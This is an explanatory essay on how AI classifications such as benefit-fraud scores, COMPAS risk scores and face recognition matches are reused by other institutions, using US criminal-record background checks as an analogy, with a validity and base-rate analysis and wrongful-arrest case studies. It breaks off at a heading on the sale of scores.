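# How AI classifications are reused by other institutions, and what can limit the harm

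## From a classification to a record that others use

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort people. A system may estimate how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent, compare a face in a photograph with faces on file, or rank job applicants. The organisation that runs the system usually acts on the result first. The result, or some trace of it, can then reach other organisations, which make their own decisions about the person without having seen how the system works. One organisation's mistake can therefore affect another's decisions, and a result good enough for one purpose may be unsuitable for the next.

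In the United States, criminal records have moved between institutions in a comparable way for decades. Police and courts create them, companies copy and sell them, and employers and landlords consult them before they hire or rent. Research and government surveys have documented this process in some detail, so it is a concrete example of how institutions reuse an official label.

### Basic terms

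An *output* is whatever an AI system returns, such as a number, a label or a passage of text. A *classification* is an output that attaches a label, score, flag or match to a particular person or case. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system and first acts on its output. A *recipient* is another institution that obtains the output, or a record based on it, and uses it in its own decision. An *intermediary* is a body that collects records or scores and passes them on, so the deployer and recipient may have no direct dealings.

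Background-check companies charge a fee to search records about a person and report what they find to an employer or landlord. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, their reports can cover credit history, salary, professional licences, driving records and drug tests as well as arrests and convictions. Employers order them on current staff as well as applicants.

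The recipient often gets something other than the classification itself. Suppose a welfare agency runs a fraud model on a claim, and the model returns 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency's threshold is 0.80, so a caseworker suspends the payments and notes the suspension in the claimant's file. A year later a landlord orders a screening report on the claimant, and it contains the words "previous benefit irregularity".

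The raw score is 0.83. A reader who also knows the model's version, threshold and error rates can still judge how much weight to give it. The caseworker's note records the action taken. It may well omit the score, and it remains true even if the score was wrong, because the agency did stop the payments. The phrase in the landlord's screening report is a later summary of that note. It omits the model, the threshold and the fact that nobody ever established fraud. If the agency later corrects its data and the same claim scores 0.40, the note and the report stay the same unless somebody edits them.

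In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give a similar hypothetical example set in a single workplace. An employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. That classification triggers an intervention plan, and a formal report is then placed on file. Neumann and Singh stress that each party in such a chain typically sees and controls only its own part.

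### The path of a criminal record

Suppose police arrest a woman for shoplifting. They take her fingerprints and send them, with the arrest charge, to the state's central repository, which holds its criminal histories. Repositories received nearly 8.5 million sets of arrest fingerprints in 2022, according to *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022* (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024), a federally funded survey by SEARCH, a consortium for justice statistics. But in 27 states police routinely release people accused of misdemeanours with a citation and no fingerprinting, and in another 16 they do so even for felonies.

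A prosecutor then decides whether to file a charge. If the prosecutor declines and doesn't tell the repository, its record can show the arrest as an open case for years. *Criminally Bad Data* (Lageson, 2023) notes that federal and state officials named this as a major cause of incomplete records. If the prosecutor does file, the court opens its own case file, so the woman now has two records, one with the repository and one with the court.

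The *disposition* is the outcome of the case, which can be a conviction, an acquittal, a dismissal, or a diversion programme that lets the defendant avoid conviction. Suppose the judge dismisses the woman's charge, which would be an ordinary result. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of eight jurisdictions, where the share of misdemeanour charges ending in dismissal or diversion ranged from 28% to 73%.

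After the clerk enters the dismissal in the court file, the repository must receive it separately and attach it to the right arrest. States differ widely in how quickly and completely this happens. Sixteen reported to Goggins and DeBacco that felony outcomes reach the repository within a day, while Indiana reported more than a year. In eleven states, a quarter or more of the outcomes received could not be linked to any arrest. On average, 73% of arrests in state databases have a recorded outcome, with Iowa at 98% and Mississippi at 17%. This average is rough because most states count an arrest as complete once it has any outcome, while 19 wait until every charge has one.

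The woman's two records also have different audiences. The repository's compiled history, known as a rap sheet, is the more protected one. Lageson reports that about half the states treat it as private. New Jersey requires fingerprints from people who want their own copy and lets third parties see it only with the subject's express consent. The Supreme Court gave the rationale for this approach in 1989, when it held that a compiled history could be private even though each entry was public somewhere. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, contrasted the results of a diligent search through courthouse files across the country with a computer summary in one place. The effort of searching had protected people's records, and lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity".

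Court files stayed open to the public throughout, and so did many jail and arrest records. Once these records went online, searching them took little work. Some courts now sell their data in bulk, and the clerk's office of Harris County, Texas, has a "data sales" desk. Local governments post arrest rosters and lists of defendants, which companies copy with automated tools (web scraping). Upturn's *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers* also lists police agencies, corrections offices and the repositories themselves as sources, and notes that screening companies often buy through intermediaries. In the woman's case, a data broker may acquire the court file and sell it to a second company that never dealt with the court.

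Cost largely explains the reliance on bulk copies. Upturn (2023) quotes a CFPB finding that RealPage, a tenant-screening company, paid a data broker $0.22 for court records, compared with $7.00 to verify such records by hand.

Finally, the woman applies for a job or a flat, and the employer or landlord orders a report. *Zombie Records* (2022), a National Consumer Law Center briefing, reports that about 94% of employers and 90% of landlords run criminal background checks. When Agan and colleagues asked 808 hiring professionals about entry-level jobs, a lower share, 70%, said their most recent firm ran such checks. Lageson cites 56 million checks a year from three companies combined and a million reports a month from a fourth, Checkr, which serves the gig economy.

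The recipient may not even see the dismissed shoplifting charge itself. Tenant reports often include the screening company's own risk score, and the CFPB notes that many landlords base their decision on it. Lageson describes a lawsuit against CoreLogic, another tenant-screening company, in which a landlord refused a woman's disabled son because of an automated decision. The landlord had only that decision and no specific information about the record behind it, a single retail theft charge without a conviction.

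### Scale, and two ways of searching

Agan and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted nearly 97 million people with a record in the FBI's Interstate Identification Index. They put this at over a third of working-age adults. Goggins and DeBacco report that by the end of 2022 the index gave access to 104.3 million records and the states' own files listed 116.4 million subjects. The state figure counts some people in more than one state and includes some who have died, so nobody knows how many living Americans have a criminal record.

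The FBI's index stores identifying details and a note of which states hold a person's record. A match automatically sends those states a request for the record. The FBI still supplies 27% of the records from its own files, and the states supply the rest. A commercial database company, by contrast, stores its own copy of each record, and that copy changes only when the company updates it.

Under an interstate compact that 35 states have ratified, a state must send its unsealed records when another state requests them for licensing and employment checks, even if its own law would forbid releasing them within the state. The requesting state's law governs how the records are used.

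An employer can request a search of a person's record by fingerprint or by name. Fingerprints link a record to one person, which Goggins and DeBacco call positive identification. They consider matches on name, sex and date of birth "not reliable" because different people can share these details. States processed about 15.5 million sets of fingerprints in 2022 for licensing, employment and regulatory checks. Some states also offer "rap back", in which the repository keeps an employee's prints and alerts the employer if police later arrest the employee.

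For most ordinary jobs, though, employers rely on name searches. A fingerprint search brings up an arrest whether or not a charge followed, as Agan and colleagues explain, while a name search brings up court charges, including dismissed ones, but will probably miss an arrest that never reached court. The woman in the example would appear in both, but a name search might also bring up somebody else with her name. Robert Stewart, a criminologist who compared private reports with official ones, told HR Dive that reliance on names and birth dates causes part of the error in private checks.

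### Sealing, expungement and the law on reports

The woman may be able to have the dismissed case cleared. *Sealing* closes a record to the public and to most employers and licensing bodies, while police, courts and sometimes researchers keep access. *Expungement*, in the strict sense Goggins and DeBacco use in their survey, destroys the paper and electronic information about the arrest. Twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia provide for both, eleven for expungement alone and eight for sealing alone. States use the terms much more loosely, however, and the same word can have different effects in different states. In Arizona, a sealed case stays on the rap sheet with a note that it is sealed.

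People traditionally had to petition a court to clear a criminal record, but several states now clear some records automatically. Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Law of 2018 has sealed nearly 40 million records belonging to more than 1.2 million people, according to Agan and colleagues, though police and judicial officers can still read them.

Clearing a record changes what the court and the repository will release, but not what a company already has in its database. Court News Ohio's *How Clean Are ‘Clean Slates’?* describes a retired man who went back to work to help pay for his daughter's college. He lost the job three days into training, after his new employer found a marijuana case more than 15 years old that a court had already sealed.

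The main federal law on such reports is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It regulates *consumer reporting agencies*, which include credit bureaus and employment background-check companies. The statutory text, as set out by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2012), defines a "consumer report" as a communication from such an agency about, among other things, a person's character, reputation or creditworthiness, for use in deciding eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes. The Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. For jobs that pay less than $75,000 a year, it also bars them from reporting charges more than seven years old that did not lead to conviction.

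These rules don't cover an employer who searches a court's website directly. In the survey by Agan and colleagues, 9% of respondents whose firms ran checks said they searched court records in-house, while as many as 85% used an agency. "People search" websites that sell public records to anyone often claim that the Act doesn't cover them either. Lageson notes that one of them, Instant Checkmate, tells customers not to use its reports for hiring, credit or housing decisions. The definition of a consumer report also excludes a report that contains only the reporting party's own transactions or experiences with the person.

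### How far criminal records resemble AI outputs

Criminal records are a useful comparison for AI classifications because a public authority creates them, many unconnected parties copy them, and people outside the original case use them to make consequential decisions. They have also been documented for decades. The US Department of Justice published a report on the quality of their data in 1985, and SEARCH has surveyed the state repositories since 1989. The scores of fraud models and the matches of face-recognition systems have not been documented over a similar period.

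The likeness has limits. First, a conviction follows a court process in which the defendant had the right to contest the charge, while an AI classification may follow no such process. Arrest records, which make up much of what circulates, are closer to a fraud flag in this respect. Lageson told The Appeal that an arrest can create a record, but that this "doesn't mean there's evidence to support it".

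American law also makes many criminal records public. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center, which tracks the legal effects of convictions, attributes the lack of limits on access to a constitutionally protected tradition of open trials. It describes Europe as more willing to restrict publication to help people reintegrate. A company's internal risk score usually starts out private, and its deployer, unlike a county court with open files, can often decide whether anyone else receives it.

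A deployer can recompute a score within minutes by correcting an input or installing a newer model, whereas a conviction stands until a court or another authority acts. Two recipients may therefore hold different scores for the same person, each an accurate copy of what the model returned at the time. Courts are slower, but they document the change. The clerk of the Franklin County Municipal Court in Ohio advises people to obtain a certified copy of the order sealing their record, so that they can show it to the next employer who finds the old case. A person whose fraud score has fallen from 0.83 to 0.40 has no such document unless the deployer chooses to issue one or the law requires it.

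## Intended use, and when a further use goes wrong

The *intended use* of an output is the decision, population and period it was designed and tested for. Suppose the welfare agency in the earlier example bought its fraud model to decide which claims a caseworker should review, and tested it on two years of past claims from the same programme. The decision is then whether to review a claim, the population is the programme's claimants, and the period lasts as long as new claims resemble the ones in the test.

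*Downstream reuse* is any use of an output by a recipient, or for a decision, that its intended use does not cover. A landlord who turns down a tenant because of the agency's score is reusing it downstream. So is the agency if it checks old scores when hiring clerks, even though the scores never leave the agency.

The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, and not every transfer counts. If several banks design a fraud flag together and test it on all their customers, a bank that acts on another's flag as planned stays within the intended use. The definition is harder to apply when nobody wrote the purpose down, or when a vendor described it so broadly, as "fighting fraud" for example, that almost any later use fits. Testing then provides a firmer limit, since a use that nobody tested falls outside the intended use even if the sales brochure mentions it.

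### Function creep, purpose limitation and contextual integrity

*Function creep* usually means the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a company that uses a system to control workers' access to its grounds, then also uses it to track attendance. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but according to the legal scholar Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. In an earlier version of the paper, Koops argues that function creep differs from innovation because people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the change is a transformation, so it escapes the debate it needs.

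Function creep is a change in a system, while downstream reuse can happen once, with one person's score. If a legislature openly debates and approves a new use, that use is not function creep in Koops's sense, but it is still downstream reuse if nobody has tested the output for that purpose.

Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception, because companies build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. Kornweitz also asks whose interests decided the "proper" purpose. Commercial practice supports the claim that repurposing is normal. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies often reuse their existing data for prediction, advertising and customer profiling. A stated purpose is therefore weak protection on its own. Kornweitz's objection doesn't settle whether an output works in its new role.

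Under *purpose limitation*, a principle of data protection law, organisations may collect personal data only for a purpose they specify in advance, and should use the data only for compatible purposes (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*). The principle concerns the purpose of a new use, not how accurate the output is in that use. A police force with a broad legal mandate might lawfully obtain a welfare score that predicts nothing relevant to its work. A hospital might have no right to give employers a diagnostic score, even with excellent evidence that the score predicts sick leave.

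Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, want to extend purpose limitation to AI models themselves. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict depression or anxiety from voice recordings, which patients volunteered to improve psychiatric care. If the finished model contains only anonymous data, European data protection law does little to prevent its sale to an insurance company, which could then use it on applicants who phone. The law does apply once the insurer scores a particular applicant, but people who need insurance can hardly refuse consent. heise online's *AI models* reports that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier found a company offering employers similar software for recognising depressed job applicants by voice.

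Under their proposal, an organisation could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on an anonymous dataset would also have to prove why the data was first collected and keep to that purpose. Both rules concern the reuse of a model or its training data, which produces new classifications of new people. Downstream reuse, as defined here, starts from an existing classification. If the hospital's model never leaves the hospital but a note reading "probable depression" reaches an employer, the proposal's main safeguard, control over who obtains the model, would not have prevented it.

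Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* deals with the movement of information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so sharing is not suspect in itself. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare or education. Each norm has five parameters:

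- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information moves, such as consent, confidence or legal compulsion

Comparing the five before and after a change can show differences that the labels "public" and "private" miss. When a court puts its paper files online, for example, the text stays the same but the recipients change. Classifications add a difficulty because they are inferred from other data. Nissenbaum's example is matching a list of welfare recipients against a list of federal employees, which can expose people who claim welfare while on the federal payroll. The norms for each list may not settle who should receive the resulting finding of fraud.

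When a new flow of information breaches an established norm, there is a presumption against it, which further argument can overturn. Nissenbaum weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. On this basis, a doctor may sometimes report a patient's disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes. But patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Such fear can arise before any data is shared. Kornweitz describes how Red Crescent workers in Syria feared government retribution after the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the US data company Palantir, although the programme said that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data.

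Moving a record can violate contextual integrity even if nobody acts on the record. Downstream reuse, however, can happen inside one organisation, and the theory has no separate parameter for use. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" by a colleague, Anupam Datta, that the theory may need one, partly because a company can acquire another firm's data by buying the firm, even where rules restrict the flow of data between them.

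Plain misuse means breaking a known rule or acting in bad faith, as when a clerk looks up a neighbour's fraud score out of curiosity. Most downstream reuse is more like off-label prescribing, in which doctors give a drug for a condition other than the one regulators approved it for. The drug may help the patient, but the trials that led to its approval tested it for a different condition. *Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) applies the term "off-label" to criminal risk scores.

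### The validity argument

The main scientific argument against untested reuse comes from psychological and educational testing. It has three premises:

1. Evidence validates a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. It doesn't validate the test in general.
2. A new use changes the population, the outcome of interest or the cost of an error.
3. Evidence from before the change doesn't show how well the score works afterwards.

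If these are true, the old validation doesn't carry over, and the new use needs evidence of its own.

The idea that validity belongs to a particular use owes much to Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. He wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning of its scores, including what that meaning implies for action. He used "score" for any summary, in words or numbers, of regularities that an assessor observes, which is broad enough to include an AI system's label. The 2014 edition of the American professional standards for testing, issued by the American Psychological Association (APA) and two other bodies, takes the same view in its chapter *Validity*. According to the chapter, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course doesn't make the test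 valid for deciding who moves up a year or for judging teachers.

Some measurement theorists object that this definition confuses what a score means with whether anyone should use it. Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, replies that test designers always work with a purpose in mind, so researchers should organise validation around particular uses too. The dispute makes little difference to the landlord. Even if validity concerns only meaning, and the agency's score is a valid measure of fraud risk, the landlord still needs separate evidence that it predicts unpaid rent.

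A new use doesn't always change something important. A second office of the same agency, for example, might review the same kind of claim from the same kind of claimant. Whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings is, in Messick's words, a "persistent and perennial empirical question". But the relevant change can be easy to miss. APA describes a school district that tests children before kindergarten and screens out those with low scores. If high scorers do better in kindergarten, the test predicts what it should, but the screening may still not benefit the children, because low scorers might gain more from attending. Predicting who will do badly is a different task from finding out whom the screening would help, even when the test, the children and the decision are the same.

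Evidence gathered under old conditions can sometimes be applied to new ones. Psychologists once concluded that every employer needed a local study, because the same employment test showed quite different correlations with job performance in different workplaces. When researchers later pooled the results of many studies, they found that in some fields much of this variation came from statistical artefacts, such as chance differences between samples. Research on *validity generalization* therefore estimates how far earlier evidence applies to a new setting. According to APA, the case for relying on earlier evidence is strong when the pooled evidence is large, consistent and representative of the new setting, and a small local study may then mislead. The case is weaker when the new setting differs markedly from those already studied.

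Validation sometimes carries over to a new use, but somebody has to show that it does. The testing standards place this duty on the user who proposes a use that the developer's evidence doesn't support. With AI classifications, that user is often a recipient such as the landlord, who has read only two or three words in a screening report and knows neither the model nor its error rates.

By this argument, an untested reuse lacks support, but it isn't necessarily wrong. A classification can also be invalid for its intended use. Kornweitz recounts a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that was used as its designers intended, to give patients health risk scores. The designers had used the cost of care as a substitute for the need for care. Because less money is spent on Black patients, they received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

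### The effect of base rates

A flag may be correct more or less often in a new population, even if the model performs exactly as before, because the *base rate* (the share of true cases in a group) can differ. For example, if a flag catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in two groups of 1,000 people, a larger share of its flags will be correct in the group with the higher base rate.

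| | 30% are true cases | 2% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases in the group | 300 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 240 | 16 |
| Other people flagged | 70 | 98 |
| All people flagged | 310 | 114 |
| Share of flagged people who are true cases | 77% | 14% |

In the second group, a tenth of the people who are not true cases are wrongly flagged, and they outnumber the correctly flagged cases by six to one because true cases are so rare. If *b* is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)). This falls to one half when *b* is about 11%.

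The calculation assumes that the two error rates are the same in both groups, which they may not be. Fraud in the second group might be subtler, so that the model catches only 60% of it, and honest members might have irregular incomes that cause the model to flag 15% of them. Fewer than 8% of the flags would then be correct. Or honest members might have such simple finances that the model wrongly flags only 2% of them. If it still caught 80% of the fraud, about 45% of the flags would be correct. The recipient can't tell which of these applies without testing the flag on its own population.

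The example applies to a recipient that runs the model on its own applicants, not to one that obtains an old flag. Someone flagged in the first group had a 77% chance of being a true case. Sending the flag to a landlord doesn't by itself change that chance, but the chance can differ depending on which flagged people the landlord is considering. Suppose the agency investigates all 310 flagged people and proves fraud in 200 cases, which the landlord can find in court records. Only 40 of the other 110 are true cases, so if a report shows a flag and the landlord finds no matching court record, the flag is right about 36% of the time. Even a correct flag indicates benefit fraud, whereas the landlord wants to know whether the applicant will pay rent.

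The harm an error does matters too. Suppose acting on a correct flag does one unit of good and acting on a wrong one does *c* units of harm. In the first group, with 240 correct flags and 70 wrong ones, acting on every flag does more good than harm only if *c* is below about 3.4. The value of *c* may be that low for a letter asking for payslips but is unlikely to be for an eviction, although the flag is equally accurate in both cases.

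### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

COMPAS is a risk assessment program from the company Northpointe. It takes information from an offender's criminal file and an interview, compares it to data on a similar group, and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe designed it to help the Department of Corrections place and manage offenders and plan their treatment.

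The state accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included high COMPAS scores for all three kinds of risk the tool measured. It also included a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

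This was downstream reuse, because the court received the score and used it for a decision that the accompanying report had expressly excluded. The population may have changed as well. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* notes that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated the software for its own population. The consequences of an error certainly changed. A wrong high score in a treatment plan may put someone on a course they don't need, whereas at sentencing it may help send them to prison.

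Collins argues that every use of such tools at sentencing is off-label. The tools predict whether someone will commit, or be arrested for, an offence of unspecified severity, and they draw on characteristics such as gender and educational history. That may be acceptable when prison staff decide how to reduce a person's risk, but Collins thinks it unacceptable for deciding how much punishment a person deserves. The developers of another widely known tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, had disclaimed that use in their manual.

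The Wisconsin judges openly discussed the move from corrections to sentencing, so the ruling itself is not function creep in Koops's sense. Even so, the original purpose is easily forgotten. In 2020 Zuiderveen Borgesius described COMPAS as a tool meant to help judges decide who should get probation, which is close to the use that the report on Loomis had warned against.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a risk score, but that the score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The trial judge had said that COMPAS merely corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. This is a weak justification for reusing the score, because the judge either didn't need it or relied on it without evidence to support that use. The score was also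 based partly on the criminal file that the judge had read, so it corroborated the other findings less than an independent source would have. *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk scores at sentencing, reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Parole is closer to the correctional work for which COMPAS was designed, but its use there has also led to litigation. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 legal actions, including one from New York. In that case, which the parties settled, prisoners alleged that the scores did not account for the maturity and rehabilitation they had shown, and that this reduced younger inmates' chances of release.

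### Credit scores, bank flags and warnings to the police

A credit score predicts whether a borrower will repay. An employer who ranks job applicants by credit score wants to predict something else, perhaps theft or poor work. The population differs too, since it may include many people whose finances suffered because they lost their last job. The employer would therefore need evidence from comparable jobs that the score predicts those outcomes. Chien and colleagues call this general mistake the "portability trap", a failure to understand the risks of repurposing an algorithm for a different context. They also list a lawsuit over the use of credit scoring in insurance, in which applicants in Texas and Florida alleged that Allstate's automated credit scoring made minority applicants pay unfairly high premiums. That case also ended in a settlement.

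Reuse is harder to judge when one bank passes a fraud flag to another. Both banks care about fraud and their customers may be similar, so evidence from the first bank may well apply at the second. But the banks may use the flag for different decisions. Suppose the first bank tested it for holding a payment for a day while staff phone the customer. If the second bank closes accounts because of the flag, a mistake does the customer far more harm. The flag may also be out of date, because the first bank may have cleared the customer an hour after sending it. The second bank could stay close to the tested use by holding the next suspicious payment while its own staff phone the customer.

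The hardest case is a warning passed to the police. Whether the evidence supports this reuse depends almost entirely on what the police do next. For example, an online service might scan messages for threats of violence so that its staff can review them. If 100 of its million users are planning an attack, a classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand other users will flag about 1,080 people. Of those, 80 people, or about 7%, will be planning an attack. That chance is far too low for an arrest, but if staff can't resolve the doubt themselves, it is a good reason for an officer to make inquiries.

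### The case for reuse

Public safety is the most obvious reason to let institutions share classifications. A doctor who reports an infectious disease, or a bank that warns another about a thief, can prevent harm to people who would never have consented to the risk. Openness is a second reason. If court records were closed, the public could not check whether judges treat defendants alike, so anyone who restricts the reuse of those records has to explain how the public could still check. Reuse also saves time and money. Employers and landlords who had to establish every fact from scratch would pay more and wait longer, as would many honest applicants.

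Perhaps the best argument for reusing a score is that even modest validity in its new role could make it better than a guess with no validity. A recipient without a score still has to decide, and may do so by instinct. The Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that the justice system makes many decisions "without consideration of tested facts of any kind", and that whether to require treatment and how long supervision should last were often decided by intuition or standard practice. Zuiderveen Borgesius, although mainly concerned with discrimination by algorithms, accepts that algorithms may still do better than human decision-makers, many of whom also discriminate.

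A score can also work in the person's favour. According to the Wisconsin court, the American Bar Association warned that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend when placed among higher-risk ones. Supporters of using risk scores at sentencing hope the scores can identify people who would do better outside prison. Virginia, the state that *Assessing Risk* examines, has long used risk assessment to divert people from prison.

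This argument compares the score with what would happen without it, so it needs evidence about both. A study that Collins cites found that a popular risk tool was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes an investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues that found COMPAS was right about reoffending 61% of the time. The investigation also found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher-risk and then not reoffend. According to *Judging Risk*, an article on how judges apply risk assessment tools, decision-makers often fail to use them consistently. If a judge follows a score only when it agrees with the judge's own guess, even a good score doesn't improve the decision.

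### Reuses that the argument leaves standing

A good deal of reuse is acceptable under the validity argument. Reuse is acceptable when the earlier evidence comes from settings like the recipient's own, as it might with two branches of one agency, or two banks that have similar customers and respond to a flag in the same way. It is also acceptable when the recipient tests the output on its own cases before relying on it, provided the test measures the outcome the recipient cares about.

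It also allows a recipient to treat a classification as a reason to look further, if doing so puts little burden on the person and can clear them. An officer who makes inquiries after a warning meets both conditions. A landlord who sees "previous benefit irregularity" and asks the applicant about it might too, but only if a satisfactory answer leads to an offer of the flat.

Research and auditing differ from other kinds of reuse because they need not lead to a decision about an individual. Obermeyer's team used health risk scores, which were meant to guide patient care, to examine the algorithm that produced them. As Kornweitz points out, that was itself a repurposing, and it uncovered the error in the scores' intended use.

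## How AI classifications reach other institutions

A classification can reach other institutions in at least four ways. Officials may act on it and create their own record, such as an arrest warrant. A company may sell it. Several agencies may put it on a list they all consult. Or the AI's deployer may report the person classified to another body, often the police.

### Conversion into an official record

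Face recognition software compares a photograph with the images in a database and returns the faces that resemble it most. Suppose the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, and a detective searches a database of ten million people. About 100 strangers will match, and if the offender isn't in the database, every match is wrong. Many police departments therefore tell officers to treat a match as an "investigative lead", meaning a reason to look for evidence.

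Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody after such a match. A woman had used a fake identity card in thefts from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota, and surveillance cameras had filmed her. The police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), they ran the photograph on the fake card through their own face recognition software. Lipps's lawyers state in a complaint, described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), that the software picked out one of her social media photos as a potential lead.

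That search could show at most whose photograph was on the card, not who had carried the card into a bank. West Fargo passed the result to detectives in Fargo, whose chief, Dave Zibolski, said they "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos. West Fargo's police never sought charges against Lipps and told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their own city.

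A Fargo detective nevertheless requested a warrant. Lipps's lawyers allege that he did not investigate thoroughly first, although she had never been to North Dakota and differed from the woman on film in build, facial features and tattoos. The Fargo police said they had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before the request, according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026). US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. The match had led to a warrant, which officers and jailers in another state could act on without knowing how the case began.

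Lipps first spent several months in a Tennessee jail while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the match may not account for all her time in custody. In North Dakota she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. Prairie Public (2026) reports that on 12 December her lawyer told the Fargo police about evidence of an alibi. Eleven days later the prosecutor, the judge and the detective agreed to dismiss the charges. Bank records had placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. When she left jail on Christmas Eve, she learned that she had lost her home and her car.

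The police were at first wrong about where the match came from. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that they initially said their detectives had used a tool from North Dakota's intelligence centre. Zibolski did not discover until March 2026, eight months after the arrest, that the match came from West Fargo. He then sent the surveillance photos to the state database, which he said the detectives should have used from the start.

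The Fargo Police Department issued *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) the day after Zibolski explained this to the press. The policy makes a match "an investigative lead only", and officers may not make an arrest or establish probable cause on a match alone. They must record which agency ran the comparison, how many leads it produced and what else supports the identification. They may not use searches by other police agencies.

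This policy came too late for Lipps, who is suing for $10 million. Her lawyers allege that the police already knew a match shouldn't be the sole basis for charges. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

The charges against her were dismissed "without prejudice", so prosecutors can charge her again if new evidence appears. Zibolski declined in March to apologise to her because the investigation was still active. According to a guide from North Dakota Courts (2021), a defendant may petition to expunge the records of an unconstitutional arrest after a dismissal. An arrest can therefore stay on record until a court grants such a petition.

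Nobody knows how common such arrests are. In January 2025 the Washington Post identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) notes that the newspaper thought these were "probably a small sample", because most departments don't have to disclose their use of the software. By April 2026 Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had counted 14. Neither count gives an error rate, which would also require the number of matches that led police to the right person. Defendants often can't supply the missing information, because they may not know that police used the software. The Post had earlier obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations from departments in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it, according to beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose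 use of facial recognition despite false arrests*.

The Post also found that police regularly made arrests on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*. The trade publication blames the police more than the technology. That is fair in the Lipps case, in which people turned a lead from the software into an accusation. But the role of the police is hard to separate from that of the technology, because a match can influence the evidence that later seems to confirm it.

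Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida is an example. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reports that the match came from a system the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for the whole state. Right on Crime, an advocacy group, reports that it was a "93% match" and that a witness picked Dillon from a photo lineup two months later. The lineup did not independently confirm the match, because police had included Dillon after software found he resembled the suspect, and a witness who remembered the suspect's face well might pick him for that resemblance. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against Dillon, and his record was cleared.

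The 93% figure is also easy to misread. Such a percentage normally measures how similar two images are on the software maker's own scale, not the probability that they show the same person. That probability also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the offender was among them. In another Florida case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a match to a man named Richardson. His lawyer said he had been at work about 400 miles away (TheGrio, 2026). The sheriff's office said the match was only one factor. When Action News Jax asked what percentage investigators treat as reliable, the office said it was still working on an answer.

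### Sale of a score

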